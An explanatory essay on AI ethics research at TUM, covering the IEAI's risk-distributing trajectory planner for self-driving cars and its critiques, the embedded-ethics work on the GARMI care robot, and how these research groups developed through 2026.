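Geisslinger et al. (2021) asked how a self-driving car should distribute risk. Geisslinger, an automotive engineer at TUM, wrote the paper with Poszler and Lütge of the IEAI and the engineers Betz and Lienkamp. Debates about self-driving cars had long centred on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose who dies. The question of distributing risk also comes up in ordinary driving. A car that passes close to a cyclist to leave more room for an oncoming van shifts risk from the van to the cyclist, even if no one crashes.

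Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, then built a planner, the part of the software that determines the car's path. They define risk as the probability of a collision times the harm it would do, $R = p \times H$. Harm is the chance of a serious injury, from 0 to 1. They estimated it from American crash records, using mass, speed, and the angle and area of impact. People in vehicles have a separate formula from pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age and gender.

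The planner repeats four steps many times during a drive:

1. It generates many possible paths and calculates the risk to each road user on each path.
2. It sorts the paths by validity. A path above a maximum acceptable risk remains available only if there is nothing better.
3. It calculates a cost for each remaining path from risk, comfort and progress, or from risk alone if no path is fully valid.
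4. It selects the path with the lowest cost.

The maximum acceptable risk is one of five ethical principles in the planner. The risk part of the cost combines the other four:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

Here $J_B$ is the average risk to all road users, and $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between any two of them. $J_M$ is the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that can shrink it. $J_R$ is a discount for people responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. The weights $w$ set how much each principle counts.

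An example with invented numbers shows how the principles can conflict. A car comes up behind a cyclist and cannot brake in time, while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The first car can squeeze past the cyclist or swing out towards the oncoming car.

| | Squeeze past | Swing out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 1% × 0.8 = 0.008 | 0 |
| Risk to the car's passenger | 0 | 2% × 0.3 = 0.006 |
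| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 2% × 0.3 = 0.006 |
| Total risk | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Worst possible harm | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Minimising average risk favours squeezing past. Protecting the worst-off person favours swinging out, whether that person is identified by worst harm or by highest risk. Equality also favours swinging out, by exactly as much as average risk favours squeezing past. With equal weights these two cancel, so the worst possible harm decides and the car swings out. If the power in $J_M$ is 1, average risk would need more than 376 times the weight of each other principle to reverse this, because small probabilities shrink the risks in the formula but not the worst harm. The weights therefore matter at least as much as the list of principles. Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights and the maximum acceptable risk open. They want a social consensus to set them, and planned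 user studies.

Geisslinger and colleagues state that the responsibility discount never leads the car to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. That is true if $J_R$ is an average, like $J_B$, but the 2022 formula makes it a sum, probably because of a notation error. With three road users, anyone with a responsibility score above one third would then get a negative weight, and the car could lower the value of its cost function by endangering them.

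The tests could not have exposed it, because the simulated road users did not react to the car and the team left out the responsibility principle. The team ran the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they compared the 100 highest values for each group. Pedestrians and cyclists faced much lower risks under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while the risk to the car itself was similar.

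The team measured success with the same kind of risk estimate that the planner was built to reduce, which makes this result less impressive. The simulated accidents were a more independent check, and in them the harm to vulnerable road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of accidents.

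Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they objected that it takes some principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. Most people care about both the total and the worst-off, so conflict alone is not a defect. But there has to be a reason for resolving the conflict one way or the other, and the open weights don't provide one.

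Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the planner estimates risk only from the car's perspective. For example, overtaking through another driver's blind spot may be safe from the car's perspective even though that driver doesn't know the car is there. In 683 simulated scenarios, counting everyone's perspective in their own planner reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The baseline was a version of their planner that counted only the car's perspective, not TUM's planner. Their point about what other drivers can see stands, but they are too harsh in saying that TUM's planner ignores differences in how badly a collision hurts each side, because its harm formulas include mass and whether a person is in a vehicle.

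### Order ethics and usable guidelines

Lütge's approach to business ethics, called order ethics, aims to improve moral conduct through the rules and incentives of competition. A company that behaves well at its own expense may lose customers to one that doesn't, so order ethicists favor rules that bind all competitors over appeals to each company's conscience.

Self-driving cars fit this pattern well. Geisslinger and colleagues note that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the risk to others, which gives manufacturers an incentive to program them that way. A manufacturer that accepted more risk for its passengers to spare cyclists could lose sales. A maximum acceptable risk that applied to every manufacturer would remove much of that disadvantage, as a speed limit does for drivers. The responsibility principle also concerns incentives, since pedestrians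 who know a car will always stop may step out in front of it.

But Geisslinger and colleagues also call user choice an important requirement. If buyers could set the weights, many would presumably choose to protect themselves, and the problem of selfish cars would return. Order ethics would support common weights, or at least narrow limits on what a buyer could change.

The project also fits the institute's stated purpose. IEAI gives its highest priority to guidelines for the ethical development and use of AI, and wants "thoroughly operational" ethical frameworks. The planner is operational in that anyone can run its public code. A regulator could not yet adopt it as a guideline, because a guideline would need values for the weights and the risk limit.

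### Ethicists in a robotics team

Müller's best-documented AI project began with engineers who already had a robot in mind. She worked with the medical ethicist Alena Buyx and the roboticist Sami Haddadin to try out embedded ethics, which places ethicists or social scientists in a technical team so that they work on problems during development. Buyx and Haddadin worked elsewhere at TUM, so the MCTS shared the project with other parts of the university.

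Buyx gave an early example in TUM's *Professor Alena Buyx on the embedded ethics approach in AI development* (2020). Engineers were planning model apartments where older people would live with robots. An open layout with few doors would let the robots move easily, but it could upset residents who were used to private rooms. The engineers had not explicitly considered this until a joint meeting.

*Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) draws on seven projects to describe an embedded researcher's work in three stages. The researcher first reads the relevant literature, identifies who has a stake in the technology and agrees on a role with the team. During development, the researcher attends meetings, observes daily work, interviews colleagues and outsiders, and may check data for bias. The researcher presents the findings to the team in workshops, and the team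 then agrees on changes. Finally, the researcher assesses what the team did about each problem and helps to publish the results, including their limits.

The pilot project, Responsible Robotics, joined TUM's Geriatronics Initiative, where 19 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers were developing technology for older people, including a humanoid robot called GARMI. The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) funded the project. In *Putting embedded ethics and social science into practice*, Breuer, Witz and colleagues (2024) report that the grant was split equally among the participating chairs in ethics, law, robotics and STS. The embedded researchers therefore did not depend on the robotics team for money. Breuer, Witz and colleagues also name LongLeif GaPa, a non-profit company, as a supporter.

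For *How Engineers' Imaginaries of Healthcare Shape Design and User Engagement* (2023), Breuer, Müller and others interviewed 18 engineers about how they pictured healthcare and its workers. They found that much of the engineers' contact with nurses aimed at "acceptance". The engineers showed nurses videos, assured them they had nothing to fear from the robot and taught them to operate a robot arm. The engineers also asked for feedback, but Breuer and colleagues argue that such events put nurses in a passive role and limit what engineers can learn from them.

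The embedded team then brought three roboticists and three nursing experts together to build Lego models and discuss what values should guide a care robot. It also ran focus groups, in which members of the public often drifted from the planned scenarios to superintelligence or robots replacing all nurses. This was little help in designing GARMI. Healthcare workers gave more useful input, and Willem and colleagues report that nursing students suggested set-ups the research team had not thought of.

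The clearest result was a data recorder. MIRMI's *Responsible Robotics*, an account by TUM's robotics institute, describes the problem as deciding whether the caregiver, the doctor or the programmer is responsible if a care robot injures a patient. The legal scholars stressed accountability, and the engineers proposed recording what the robot did. Focus groups led by the social scientists added that people without technical training should be able to understand the record, so the team designed a tool that shows an incident visually. bidt's *RESPONSIBLE ROBOTICS (RR-AI)* also lists encryption and keeping data to a minimum among the proposals.

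The recorder shows that embedded researchers can change a design. The evidence that they change how engineers think is weaker, because the people who report it took part in the project and had no similar team without ethicists for comparison. Breuer and colleagues call this evidence tentative. Their team arrived two years after the initiative's launch and after the decision to build a care robot, so it could influence only what kind of robot the engineers built.

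Embedded ethics also can't guarantee that anyone acts on the ethicists' advice. McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded ethics*, warn that ethicists may work under much more powerful people, and that companies may ignore them when ethics conflicts with profit. They think regulation or certification will sometimes be necessary to keep embedded ethics from becoming ethics washing, and leave open who would pay for it in industry. Buyx had already said in 2020 that one could not be certain of avoiding ethics washing. Cost is another limit, because Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time post for a project's whole duration.

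### What each approach can miss

The driving project makes explicit how a car's planning software distributes risk, which is a value choice. All such software distributes risk, if only through the distance it keeps from a cyclist, but few people outside the company that develops it can see how. If the weights and the risk limit are public, a cyclists' association can object to a particular number.

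A cost function, though, covers only what someone thought to include. A formula for the robots' safety and speed would not have revealed the trouble with the open-plan apartments unless someone had already listed privacy as a cost. Embedded researchers are meant to notice such omissions. In the driving project, they might have asked whether American crash records were a good basis for judging harm on German roads, or who should help decide what counts as harm.

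Close attention to context is a strength of embedded ethics, but *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) repeats an objection by Bleher and Braun that it leaves the approach without an overarching framework for decisions in different settings. McLennan and colleagues ask ethicists to say which ethical theory they are using and why it suits the project, rather than prescribing one. This makes their reasoning easier to check, but two teams facing the same problem could still reach opposite answers. A car manufacturer deciding how much risk to a cyclist is too much needs a general rule, so the IEAI's approach is more useful in that case.

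### Staff and posts

The MCTS was much larger than the IEAI and had more professors. In April 2024 the IEAI listed ten people, several of them under specific projects, such as a mobile AI system for diabetes care or AI in cities.

The institute found much of its engineering expertise elsewhere at TUM. The planner paper had one author from the IEAI, Poszler, and two from the Institute of Automotive Technology, Geisslinger and Lienkamp. The rule on paired projects made such partnerships normal. They let a small institute work on cars, medicine and social media without hiring engineers for each, but an engineering partner can leave when the project ends.

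Both bodies relied on temporary researchers. Svenja Breuer and Maximilian Braun worked on the robot project as doctoral researchers at the MCTS. Breuer and colleagues write that joint work became harder to take on as their doctorates advanced, because universities mainly reward work within a discipline. But Müller's professorship did not depend on the robot grant, so Müller could continue the research after the funding ended in June 2023. At the IEAI, continuing research beyond individual projects fell largely to Lütge.

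Few people seem to have worked in both bodies. Sabine Maasen, who directed the MCTS and sat on the IEAI's selection committee, is the clearest example. The driving papers have five authors, none of whom co-wrote the 2022 or 2024 papers on embedded ethics, even though both projects began while the IEAI was part of the MCTS.

### Research in 2026

The IEAI now has three hubs, on finance, psychology, and space and defence. The psychology hub, led by Auxane Boch, studies how people and AI systems affect each other (IEAI, *Psyche.AI*). The hub's publications cover social robots, video games and the one-sided attachments people form to AI. The institute's website lists a 2026 edition of its Responsible AI Forum, after those of 2021 and 2023.

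The hub's work overlaps with that of the STS Department, which succeeded the MCTS in 2021. The hub's publications include two from 2023 on robots in healthcare and a 2026 article on people and machines in construction that uses qualitative research with experts, a method common in STS. The emphasis still differs. The psychology hub studies how to design and govern AI well, while *Toward caring imaginaries in healthcare robotics*, a 2026 conference paper by Breuer and Müller, examines how policymakers, engineers and nurses arrive at competing ideas of what healthcare robots are for, and how marginalised views could change those ideas. Schmitz (2026) reports that TUM's roboticists and designers have developed a new version of GARMI.

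Work on embedded ethics also takes place outside the department, at the Center for Responsible AI Technologies. TUM, the University of Augsburg and the Munich School of Philosophy founded the center in February 2022 with Bavarian state money and three new professorships, as reported in the Munich School of Philosophy's *"Center for Responsible AI Technologies" founded* (2022). Former MCTS staff take part. Müller and Breuer, whom bidt lists as MCTS researchers, gave the center as an affiliation in 2024, as did Buyx.

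MedAIcine, the pilot project of the Center for Responsible AI Technologies, places researchers in teams that develop AI for medical images. Willem and colleagues report that the project tested models that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. The performance gap between men and women was larger among older patients, which put older women at a particular disadvantage. Checking sex and age separately could have missed this. The center now also studies the social effects of AI in industrial production. Its 2026 programme included a forum in July and a conference on law and technology in November.

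The center's founders did not entirely share the embedded researchers' doubts about promoting acceptance. Johannes Wallacher, president of the Munich School of Philosophy, said at the founding that bringing philosophy and social science into AI development would also increase social acceptance of AI. Eight days earlier, McLennan, Müller, Buyx and their co-authors had warned in print that ethicists should keep their work separate from efforts to make products more acceptable.
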